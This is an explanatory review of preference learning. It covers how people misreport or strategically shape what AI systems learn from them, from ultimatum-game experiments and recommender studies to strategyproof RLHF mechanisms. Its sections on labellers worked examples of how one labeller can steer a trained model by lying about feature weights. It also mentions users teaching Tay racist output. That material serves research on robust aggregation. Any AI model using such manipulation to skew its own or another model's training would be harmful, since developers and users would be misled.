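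Lists may produce higher numbers because people miscount. Coffman and colleagues checked this by replacing the sensitive statements with eight harmless ones, and the two methods' results did not differ significantly for seven of them. But Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that compared list experiments with records for each individual, and in both the lists were less accurate than direct questions. Among the Ugandan businesses, the rate of false admissions of tax evasion was about 18 per cent with lists and 5 per cent with direct questions. In the other study, on voter turnout, some people seem to have picked a plausible number without counting. Miscounting could therefore explain some of the gap in the American results, although the harmless statements suggest that it doesn't explain most of it.

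Even an accurate list experiment gives a developer only a percentage for the whole group. It could show that labellers understate some preference by ten percentage points, but not which labels to change. An assistant that serves one person still has to work out whether that person is hiding something.

### Alice's poker hand

Stuart Armstrong, who objected to the assumption that people know their own reward function, uses an example by Xavier O'Rourke to show how hard this can be. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of poker. Alice has four tens, and only a straight flush would beat her. Bob has raised the bet, and she can either call (match his bet and compare cards) or fold and let him take the pot. She may think a straight flush is too unlikely to worry about, or may take Bob's confidence as a sign that he has one.

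Alice may want to win money. Or she may want to go home with Bob and think he will be more receptive if he wins, in which case she wants to lose as much as she can.

| | Alice thinks Bob's hand is worse | Alice thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants to win money | Call | Fold |
| Alice wants to lose to Bob | Fold | Call |

If she calls, she may want money and expect to win, or she may be pursuing Bob and expect to lose. Folding is equally ambiguous. Her action rules out two of the four combinations of goal and belief, but both goals and both beliefs remain possible.

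Suppose a learner starts out thinking the two goals equally likely, and gives probability p to her believing that Bob's hand is worse, whichever goal she has. When she calls, Bayes' rule gives

P(money | call) = ½p / (½p + ½(1 − p)) = p

The learner can only be as sure of her goal as it already was of her belief. If p = 0.5, it learns nothing from the call about what she wants. If p = 0.95, it becomes 95 per cent sure that she wants money. It could try to raise its confidence by asking her what she thinks of Bob's hand, but poker players have good reason not to explain how they read their opponents.

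Watching her play other hands may not help either. Even if she wants Bob, she might play hard for money early in the evening so that he enjoys beating a worthy opponent at the end. Even if she mainly wants money, she might be happy to flirt with him as a consolation prize. If someone asks her outright, she may lie about her attraction to him because admitting it could spoil her chances. She may also tell the truth, or tell it in a way she expects people not to believe.

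One objection is that the example gives Alice too few actions. If she could also raise the bet, her three actions might distinguish the four combinations better. Armstrong replies that a more realistic game also allows more beliefs and goals. Alice might raise to frighten Bob into folding, depending on how she expects him to react, or she might want some mixture of money and Bob. Adding actions therefore doesn't guarantee that they will outnumber the explanations.

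The objection is stronger if the learner can also observe Alice away from the card table. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that other evidence would normally show what she wants, such as how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. This seems right for most people, who can't keep up an act everywhere. But the learner needs to see Alice when she has no reason to pretend, and people often keep those occasions private. In Kuran's model, citizens who think everyone else supports the government give the same false answer in every public setting.

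Armstrong replies that even these situations are revealing only to an observer who already makes assumptions about people. We take a confession to a close friend as sincere because we assume that people tend to confide in their friends. An agent could want Bob but behave in every situation exactly like a woman who wants money. Such a person would be very strange, but without assumptions about people, an observer could not rule them out from behaviour alone. This is an instance of a more general impossibility result.

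Armstrong is still fairly optimistic, because people largely share these assumptions. They usually agree, for example, on whether someone is angry or whether drink has impaired someone's judgement. He proposes that an AI system should learn the assumptions from people and then use them to interpret Alice. A commenter on the post objected that extracting those assumptions from people is no easier than extracting their preferences, and that people's judgements of each other can be wrong. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but thinks both problems can be solved, partly by looking at how a mind reaches its decisions as well as at what it does.

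## Do people act differently when they know a machine is learning from them?

People who rate chatbot answers or press "like" on a song may think about what a learning system will infer from their actions, as Alice did about Bob when she played poker. Their behaviour is strategic if they act to change what the system does later, at the expense of showing what they want at that moment. They can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. Most models of humans in value learning treat an action as a response to the person's immediate situation, so they don't account for actions meant to teach the system.

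### Teaching a machine to be fair

The most direct experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both players get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total.

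In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people play 24 rounds of the ultimatum game as the responder, with $10 to divide in each round. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another participant. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted those of $3 or less as unfair. They told 110 of the players that an AI would learn from their choices and that they would face it in a follow-up session. In every round, these players saw a reminder, which was a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 heard nothing about training.

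The players who thought they were training an AI rejected significantly more of the unfair offers, but the groups did not differ significantly on the fair ones. Players received 5 per cent of their share from one randomly drawn round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents.

They may have seen this as an investment, since the follow-up session paid bonuses at three times the rate and a fairer AI would have offered them more. To test this possibility in a second experiment, the researchers told 127 players that they would face the AI themselves, and 107 that only other people would. A control group of 101 again heard nothing. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no detectable difference between the two. Personal gain therefore can't be the whole explanation, although Treiman and colleagues note that people may have hoped strangers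 would return the favour.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same shift across five experiments. The researchers also invited people back for another session and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had trained an AI in the earlier session still played the way they had while training it, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

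### A hidden preference or a new one?

One interpretation is that training hid what these people ordinarily prefer. A player who turned down $3 might have taken it if no machine had been learning from her, in which case a system trained on her choices would overestimate how much money she will give up to avoid an unfair deal. Another interpretation is that training let her express a wish about how machines should treat people, which she couldn't do in an ordinary round of the game.

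How a developer should interpret the player's rejections depends on what the system will do. If it will negotiate a phone contract for her, learning from those rejections would make it turn down deals she would have been glad to accept. If it will instead divide money among strangers, her rejections taught it what she wanted it to learn. The record of her choices doesn't show which use she had in mind.

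In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news report from the researchers' university, Kool warned that the team had not asked players about their motives. Telling them about the training may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without any thought of the consequences.

A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tested this by having the AI learn to respond to proposals that the players themselves, or other participants, would make in a later session. A player who expects to propose splits to this AI should want it to accept low offers. Accepting low offers herself would earn her money now and teach the AI to accept them from her later. Players rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The result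 is evidence against players carefully calculating their earnings, but it doesn't settle whether they sincerely wanted machines to refuse stingy offers, because someone who wanted that would also have rejected the offers.

The webcam picture points to another possible explanation. People who feel watched may behave more respectably, as they do in telephone interviews, whatever they think about AI. If so, any notice that training is under way might change their behaviour. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) found that notice alone wasn't enough. Participants could agree to AI training and then choose whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment,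 a longer notice had about the same effect as a brief one.

The people who chose to read may have cared more about fairness from the start, so the information may not have caused the whole difference. Either way, a developer who asks for consent gets a mixture of informed and uninformed behaviour. If the habit found in 2024 is general, telling people that training has stopped may not restore their earlier behaviour.

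One research group ran all these experiments, using one game played for small sums. Earlier studies of the ultimatum game found that people accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher, so people may be less willing to teach a machine fairness when it costs them more than 15 cents. People also teach machines things other than fairness. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours.

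### Steering a recommender

Someone who uses a music or video service has a more ordinary reason to influence an algorithm, because it will choose what she hears or sees tomorrow. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe two policies that such a user might follow. Let Z be a recommended item, B the user's behaviour towards it, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing "like", and U(Z, B) the payoff she gets from that behaviour at the time. The naive policy looks only at this payoff:

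π_naive(Z) = the B that maximises U(Z, B)

The strategic policy takes account of all T recommendations she expects to receive:

π_strat = the policy that maximises E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

The expectation E depends on A, the algorithm she believes turns her past behaviour into new recommendations. She may be wrong about A, but she acts on her belief. If she expects only one recommendation, the two policies are the same.

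Suppose a user expects ten videos, and the first shows a cat. Watching a cat video is worth 1 to her, watching any other video is worth 2, and skipping a video is worth 0. She believes that the remaining nine will also show cats if she watches this one, but not if she skips it. Watching would bring her 1 + 9 = 10 in total, and skipping would bring 0 + 18 = 18, so she skips. A platform that assumes she is naive will infer that she dislikes cat videos. If she believed that the algorithm used only likes, she would watch the video without pressing "like" and get 1 + 18 = 19. Her choice changes with her beliefs about the algorithm, even though her tastes stay the same. She also differs from a user who watches videos against her own longer-term wishes, because she endorses her plan.

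The naive policy depends on neither A nor T, so researchers can test for strategic behaviour by changing what people believe about each. Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analysed data from 657 of them. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random, so participants could not affect which songs came next, and any differences between groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

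The researchers told half the participants that the system would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the others that the study was about the general population's taste in music. On average, those who expected recommendations pressed "like" or "dislike" 3.6 more times and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They also listened to each song for less time, as if sacrificing some enjoyment to give the algorithm more feedback.

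To vary A, the researchers told participants different things before the second session. They told one group that the algorithm would now rely more on likes and dislikes, and another that it would rely more on listening time. They told a third group only to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. The group told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the group told about listening time. This is about 1.8 times as many, though the paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. Participants told about listening time did not listen for significantly longer or shorter on average. They seemed to vary their listening time more from song to song, but this could have been due to chance.

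### Were they just doing as they were told?

If a researcher tells participants that likes matter, they may press "like" more often to please the researcher, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Cen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains their results. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so they could hardly guess that the researchers were comparing it with another. Those who expected recommendations also made about seven more clicks on the player's other controls, which nobody had mentioned. The group told about listening time pressed "like" and "dislike" less often than the group told nothing, although its instructions did not mention those buttons. And people under 35 responded to the promise of recommendations mainly by skipping songs, while older people responded more by rating songs and using the controls. A wish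 to please the researchers would not obviously produce this age difference.

These arguments are more convincing for the promise of recommendations than for the information about the algorithm. If people pressed "like" more often to improve their own recommendations, the information should have had a larger effect on those who expected to receive recommendations. It didn't, which Cen and colleagues find surprising. They suggest that people brought habits from other services and assumed that ratings count most, but people would also have behaved this way if they were just following the instructions.

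Extra ratings can also be honest. A participant who starts pressing "like" on every song she enjoys, when she previously wouldn't have bothered, gives a fuller account of her tastes. The evidence that people give false signals comes from the follow-up survey. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved punk and wanted to hear similar bands. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from songs they liked, so that similar artists would not fill their feed. A third kept videos playing that they might like or dislike and left the room, hoping to stay unpredictable. For these users, whether they press "like" may indicate the opposite of how they feel about a song.

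About 47 per cent of participants clearly reported behaving strategically on the services they normally use. This figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the share varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Some answers were also more about privacy than about teaching the algorithm, such as searching for embarrassing things only in a private browser window.

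Strategic users make it hard for a platform to compare two algorithms. Suppose a service tries out a new recommender and likes go up. As Cen and colleagues point out, users may enjoy the new recommendations less and be pressing the button more often to steer the algorithm toward something else. The service would normally conclude that users prefer the new recommendations.

### Behaviour on live platforms

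Interviews and surveys suggest that people also act differently outside the laboratory when they know a machine is learning from them. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared so that their feeds would fit their identities. Some also wanted to change other people's feeds, because they thought the platform was suppressing content from marginalised groups. The users acted on "folk theories" of how the algorithm works, which may be wrong. A recommender that tried to correct for strategic behaviour would therefore have to model each user's beliefs about the algorithm as well as their tastes.

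Field experiments on deliberate steering are harder to find, but *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) shows how a recommender can treat temporary behaviour as lasting preference. The field experiment followed users of a platform that ran a content-moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed people's behaviour while it lasted, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and kept adjusting their feeds afterwards. This made the platform more engaging than its operators had intended. The users weren't trying to teach the recommender anything, but the result is relevant to strategic behaviour because in both cases the recommender learns from actions that people took for a passing reason.

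A system may not be able to detect such an error by checking its predictions, because people sometimes adjust their behaviour to match them. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people chose between taking one box and two in each of five rounds, and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. When the AI predicted two boxes every time, its accuracy rose from round to round only because more people chose two boxes.

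### When people try to teach honestly

A person who shares a goal with a machine may change her behaviour only to make that goal clearer. The paperclip maker who made one paperclip and one staple to request 50 of each was doing this. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person pedagogic if she picks actions that would help a learner work out her goal, and literal if she simply pursues it, with the occasional errors of Boltzmann rationality. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes it is learning from.

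In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone keep to the pavement. A literal robot assumes she would have done this half the time if grass were allowed, and every time if it were forbidden. By Bayes' rule, the probability that grass is allowed falls to ½ / (½ + 1), or one third. A pedagogic robot assumes she would have crossed the grass if it were allowed, so the probability falls to zero.

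The literal robot's conclusion is too weak if she was teaching, and the pedagogic robot's is far too strong if she was just walking home. In that second case, the pedagogic robot will never walk on grass that it was free to use.

One might expect the worse mistake to vary from task to task. Milli and Dragan prove that it doesn't, for any game in which human and robot share the same payoff. With the human named first and the robot second, the payoffs rank as follows:

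U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof has one step for each inequality. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot can't raise the payoff. Second, a pedagogic human by definition does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human would. Third, the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't raise the payoff either. A robot that mistakes a literal human for a pedagogic one therefore never does better than a robot that makes the opposite mistake.

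### The literal robot and real teachers

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Each person moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only from their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once, which someone trying only to reach the goal efficiently would not do.

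As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just walking than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But when both robots watched people who were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the reward function slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that the pedagogic robot lost its expected advantage than that the literal robot is better. The pedagogic robot did outperform the literal robot in simulations where the teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly.

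Real teachers evidently differed from the model. The literal model fit 90 per cent of the ordinary walkers better, but the pedagogic model fit only 70 per cent of the people who had a reason to teach better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways that hurt its accuracy more.

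A human model that predicts teachers better does not necessarily help a robot infer what they want. Milli and Dragan found that a blend of the two models predicted teachers' behaviour much better than either alone, yet the robot that used it inferred rewards no more accurately. They also show that better prediction can make inference worse. In a kitchen version of their example, three people want tea and six want coffee. Two of the tea drinkers take out teabags, four of the coffee drinkers grind beans, and the other three people, one who wants tea and two who want coffee, put the kettle on. Suppose a robot wrongly assumes the two drinks are equally popular, but correctly expects a third of each group to put the kettle on. When it sees someone do so, it will think tea and coffee equally likely. If it instead expects two thirds of coffee drinkers to put the kettle on, it predicts their behaviour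 less well, but it will correctly think coffee twice as likely as tea, because its mistake about behaviour happens to offset its mistake about popularity.

The people in the grid experiment thought they were teaching another person, so they might have taught a robot differently. The theorem also covers only people who share the robot's payoff, so it doesn't apply to a user who wants to stay unpredictable, or to labellers with conflicting aims who misreport their preferences to outweigh one another.

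### Instructions to an imagined machine

A person who tells a machine what to do also relies on beliefs about it. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) describe a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. She expects it to use good leaves but doesn't say so. The robot follows her request but doesn't make the tea she wanted, because it uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard.

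Suppose she also explains how to make the tea: fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and brew them. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb, so it will fail if it treats her plan purely as an instruction. To use the plan as evidence about her goal, the robot has to work out what she thought would happen. She expected the plan to end with good tea and a ladder standing by the cupboard, and she may care about only one of these. The robot can then look for another way to reach the good leaves. To do this, it needs to know what she believes about its abilities, because the plan makes sense only for a robot that can climb.

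When someone asks a robot to make tea, asking her whether she has left anything out is unlikely to help. As Mechergui and Sreedharan point out, she would never think to specify that tea should contain water, because she can't imagine anyone making it without. The robot would have to ask whether she would mind tea without water, and ask similar questions about other features she expects, while keeping the number of questions as low as possible.

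## What can one dishonest labeller do to a trained model?

When several people label the training data for one model, each may gain by exaggerating. Suppose three labellers want a chatbot's answers to be 2, 3 and 10 paragraphs long, and the developer uses the average, which is 5. If the third labeller says 25, the average becomes 10, which is what she wants. If the developer used the median, the answers would be 3 paragraphs long whether she said 10 or 25. She could shift the median only by naming a number below 3, which would make the answers shorter.

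A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The median is strategyproof here if everyone wants the length to be as close as possible to their own favourite. It works because it doesn't depend on how far the third labeller's favourite is from the others', but that is also true when she is honest and has a good reason to want long answers.

### Labellers with conflicting aims

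Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same problem in RLHF. In their model, each labeller i has her own reward function,

r_i(s, a) = θ_i · φ(s, a)

where φ(s, a) lists the features of action a in situation s, and θ_i lists the weight she gives to each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the reward. Honest labellers compare outputs by the Boltzmann formula with their real weights. A dishonest labeller picks false weights and answers as if they were hers. The developer wants the policy with the highest social welfare, which is the average of the labellers' real rewards.

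Suppose one labeller cares only about how detailed an answer is, and another only about how friendly it is. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for friendliness. If both labellers are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B only 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give A. Now suppose the first labeller pretends that friendliness annoys her as much as detail pleases her. A then seems worth 0 to her, so its total drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, and the developer chooses B. Her real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeller's falls from 0.5 to 0.

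Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example to show that Pessimistic Social Welfare, a recent method for combining diverse preferences, is not strategyproof. If the second labeller cares equally about both features, the same lie works on MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

### Exaggerating something nobody cares about

A single lie can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about mentions of her football club, also with a weight of 1. The developer can train one of two policies:

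| | Accuracy | Mentions of the club | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

Policy A is worth 9.9 in total, while policy B is worth only 0.1, all of it to the eleventh labeller. Exaggerating her love of the club tenfold would raise B's apparent total only to 1, so she instead claims to give a weight of 10 to rhyme, which nobody cares about. B now appears to be worth 9.95, so the developer trains a model that rhymes and is always wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a lie of this kind can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad under Pessimistic Social Welfare, even when the developer has unlimited data.

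Labellers don't report their weights, so the eleventh labeller has to convey hers through her choices. An honest labeller with a weight of 1 sometimes picks the less accurate answer, but to convey a weight of 10, she must choose rhyme over prose practically every time. The attack works because the method treats her consistency as a sign that she has ten times as much at stake. If the method capped every weight at 1, her lie would add only 0.995 to B's total. She also needs to know that the policy with her club in it is the one that rhymes, which few real labellers could find out.

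### The price of a strategyproof method

A developer might look for a method under which no labeller can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labellers. With ten labellers, that is a tenth. Collecting more comparisons does not raise this limit.

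The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns voting rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three candidates can win, then it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by turning an election into an RLHF problem. Candidates become actions, each with its own feature, and voters become labellers, each of whom gets a reward of 1 from her favourite, almost 1 from her second choice and almost 0 from the rest. A strategyproof RLHF method would therefore give a strategyproof voting rule, so the method must either always follow one labeller's preferences or choose from only two actions.

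A method that obeys one labeller can go badly wrong, and so can a method that can choose between only two actions. Suppose the first method obeys Ann, whose favourite action is everyone else's last choice and whose second choice is everyone else's favourite. Her favourite gives a total reward of about 1, but her second choice would have given a total of about k. The two-action method fails when all the labellers agree that two other actions are the best.

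Picking a labeller at random doesn't solve the problem. If k labellers each have a different favourite but share a second choice, the chosen labeller's favourite has a total value of about 1 across all labellers, compared with about k for the shared second choice.

### Taking the median of each preference

To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best fits a labeller's comparisons. The method works in four steps:

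1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately.
2. Surround each estimate with a region of other weights that fit her answers reasonably well.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, and repeat this for all the weights in their regions.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

In the football example, ten of the eleven labellers give rhyme a weight of zero, so the median stays at zero whatever the eleventh claims.

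The method requires that the system can adjust each feature independently. The best policy then maximises every feature with a positive median weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. In effect, labellers decide each feature by majority vote, so someone who wants more of a feature can't gain by voting against it and may end up with less.

If features come bundled together, a labeller may still gain by lying. In the example of answers A and B, if three labellers honestly give detail and friendliness weights of (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), the medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so A scores 0.45 and beats B, which scores 0.375. By her own weights, the first labeller prefers B (0.75) to A (0.7). If she claims not to care about friendliness, its median falls to 0, A's score falls to 0.25, and B wins.

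Even with independent features, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Estimation errors can give a median the wrong sign, and this leaves some room for profitable lies. With high probability, a labeller's gain from lying is at most

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons she makes, d the number of features, k the number of labellers, δ the chance that the bound fails and C a constant. The number κ is large if her comparisons reveal little about some policy that the system might adopt. The developer chooses what she compares, so she can't increase κ herself. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, and at some point a lie is no longer worth the trouble of working it out. The bound does nothing about a labeller who answers carelessly or enjoys causing harm.

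Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the method approaches the best possible welfare as labellers and comparisons increase. This requires the median weight to approach the average weight, which is a reasonable assumption if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. If seven labellers in ten give a feature a weight of −1 and three give it +10, the average is 2.3 and the median is −1, and adding more labellers in the same proportions changes neither. The method would then remove the feature, even though the minority would lose far more than the majority would gain.

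### Charging for influence, or paying for honesty

Another approach keeps the average and makes people pay for the influence they have. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city. They show that without charges, a group can usually do better by misreporting its preferences. Their solution adapts a well-known scheme from economics, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each group pays for the loss it causes the others:

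payment = others' welfare without the group − others' welfare with the group

In the example of detail and friendliness, the first labeller pays nothing if she is honest, because the developer would have chosen A without her. If she lies, the developer chooses B and the other labeller loses 0.5, so the first labeller pays 0.5. That leaves her with 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 she would have had if she had been honest.

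Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small language model, with two simulated groups that wanted harmlessness and humour. Without charges, a group gained by overstating its size or by playing down what the other group wanted. With charges, honesty was best in every case they tried. But computing the exact charges takes an extra training run for each group. The company could instead reuse versions of the model saved during training, but then honesty is no longer guaranteed to be best.

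Hospitals might accept such a bill, but a hired labeller expects to be paid. A developer could instead vary the labeller's pay, but nobody can check a report of taste against the facts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes for such cases, such as Bayesian truth serum, which pays people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model labellers who may be lazy as well as dishonest. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but had not yet proved that it gives labellers the right incentives.

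### Ordinary RLHF as an election

Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons without using medians or charges. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the reward function ranks outputs by how often people prefer them to the alternatives.

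Voters can manipulate a Borda count by ranking dishonestly. Suppose two labellers rank four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. First place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and fourth 0, so A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the third labeller pretends that A is the worst answer, A drops to 6 points and B wins. Two of the three labellers still prefer A to B, but the reward model now gives B the higher score.

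The Borda count can also mislead when everyone is honest, because it doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose this information has a value of 10 for each of the 20 per cent of users who need it and −1 for each of the others. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80 per cent of users prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. A student who needs the information therefore has a reason to mark down other answers she likes.

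*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. In its model, the system chooses between two answers with a probability that depends on their scores, rather than always giving the highest-scoring one. If labellers make no random errors, ordinary RLHF then has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as picking a labeller at random for each question and giving the answer she would choose. This is strategyproof, because a labeller who lies only makes the system more likely to choose the answer she likes less. The result does not apply if a developer trains the model to give the highest-scoring answer every time, as in the Borda example.

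Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured how much welfare is lost by choosing a labeller at random in this way. In theory the loss has no limit, and it is worst when, as in the Pell Grant example, a small group feels strongly and a large majority mildly disagrees. They found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people differed more in how strongly they felt than in what they wanted. These calculations assume that people answered honestly and that a weighted sum of features describes their preferences.

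### What paid labellers want

These results assume that labellers care what the model does. Some people do, like the players who gave up money to teach an AI fairness. But many labellers will never use the model they train. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats labellers as strategic only once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Evidence of paid labellers lying to steer a model is hard to find.

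A labeller has a more obvious interest in pleasing her employer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI selected labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company tended to turn down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions, and said openly that they were aligning the model to "our preferences". A labeller who wanted to keep this job would report what she thought the researchers preferred. The researchers had asked for this, so her labels would mislead developers only if they took them as evidence of her own values.

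Labellers paid by the task also earn more per hour if they work quickly, and a chatbot can do much of the work. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT could classify tweets and news articles for about a thirtieth of what Mechanical Turk workers cost, and usually more accurately. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on the same platform used a language model to summarise abstracts.

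In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, another platform, and estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a chatbot. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate was 28 per cent with no restrictions and 16 per cent when the researchers asked workers not to use chatbots and showed the text as an image to make copying harder. Strict checks, such as looking for fragments of ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text, caught 31 workers, of whom only 11 admitted using a chatbot.

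These figures date from 2023 and concern writing, where a chatbot saves more effort than it does in choosing the better of two answers. But if labellers do use chatbots to make their comparisons, the error may be harder to remove than one person's lie. The summaries that appeared to come from chatbots were much more alike than the human ones, so chatbot labels might also err in the same direction. Taking the median would only partly correct for this. If 30 of 100 labellers give answers that are too high, the median falls at about the 50th lowest of the 70 honest answers instead of the 35th.

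Developers can look for bad labels without knowing what caused them. Fujisawa et al. (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, found many apparent errors in a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, and models trained without them performed better. These results don't show whether the labellers were careless, mistaken or dishonest.

Deliberate manipulation seems more likely when the labels come from a chatbot's own users, who will be using the trained model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on labellers' incentives usually assumes the labellers are hired professionals, and proposes filtering and weighting the labels of unvetted users. Someone who rates answers to improve her own recommendations mostly affects herself, but if a company pools her ratings with others' to train a shared model, they affect everyone who uses it.

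## When is what people want a poor guide to what is good?

Even if every labeller and user knew what they wanted and showed it honestly, and a system inferred it correctly, the system could still do harm by acting on it. People sometimes want things they don't think are worth having, or things that would leave someone else worse off. They may also ask for very little because they have never had the chance of more.

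### Bob's cigarettes

Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker named Bob. If an assistant offered him a cigarette, he would take it, and the assistant would be right to infer that he wanted one. But most people who knew Bob would not say that he values smoking. Steinhardt and Evans think we judge this from our experience of addiction and our insight into what people care about, which are hard to turn into formal assumptions for a learning system.

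Economists similarly distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008, *How are preferences revealed?*). It is sometimes reasonable to assume the two are the same. They are more likely to differ when people go along with a default, face a complicated decision, have little experience of it, are the target of marketing, or have to weigh the present against the future. For example, an employee who leaves her pension contributions at her firm's default rate may never have thought about them, so they are weak evidence of how much she wants to save.

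Beshears and colleagues still treat behaviour as evidence of what people value. One method they suggest is looking at what people do when they have to make an active choice. A learner could also use some of a person's choices to judge the others. If Bob smokes but buys nicotine patches every January, his own behaviour gives an assistant a reason to doubt that his smoking shows what he values.

### More engagement and less welfare

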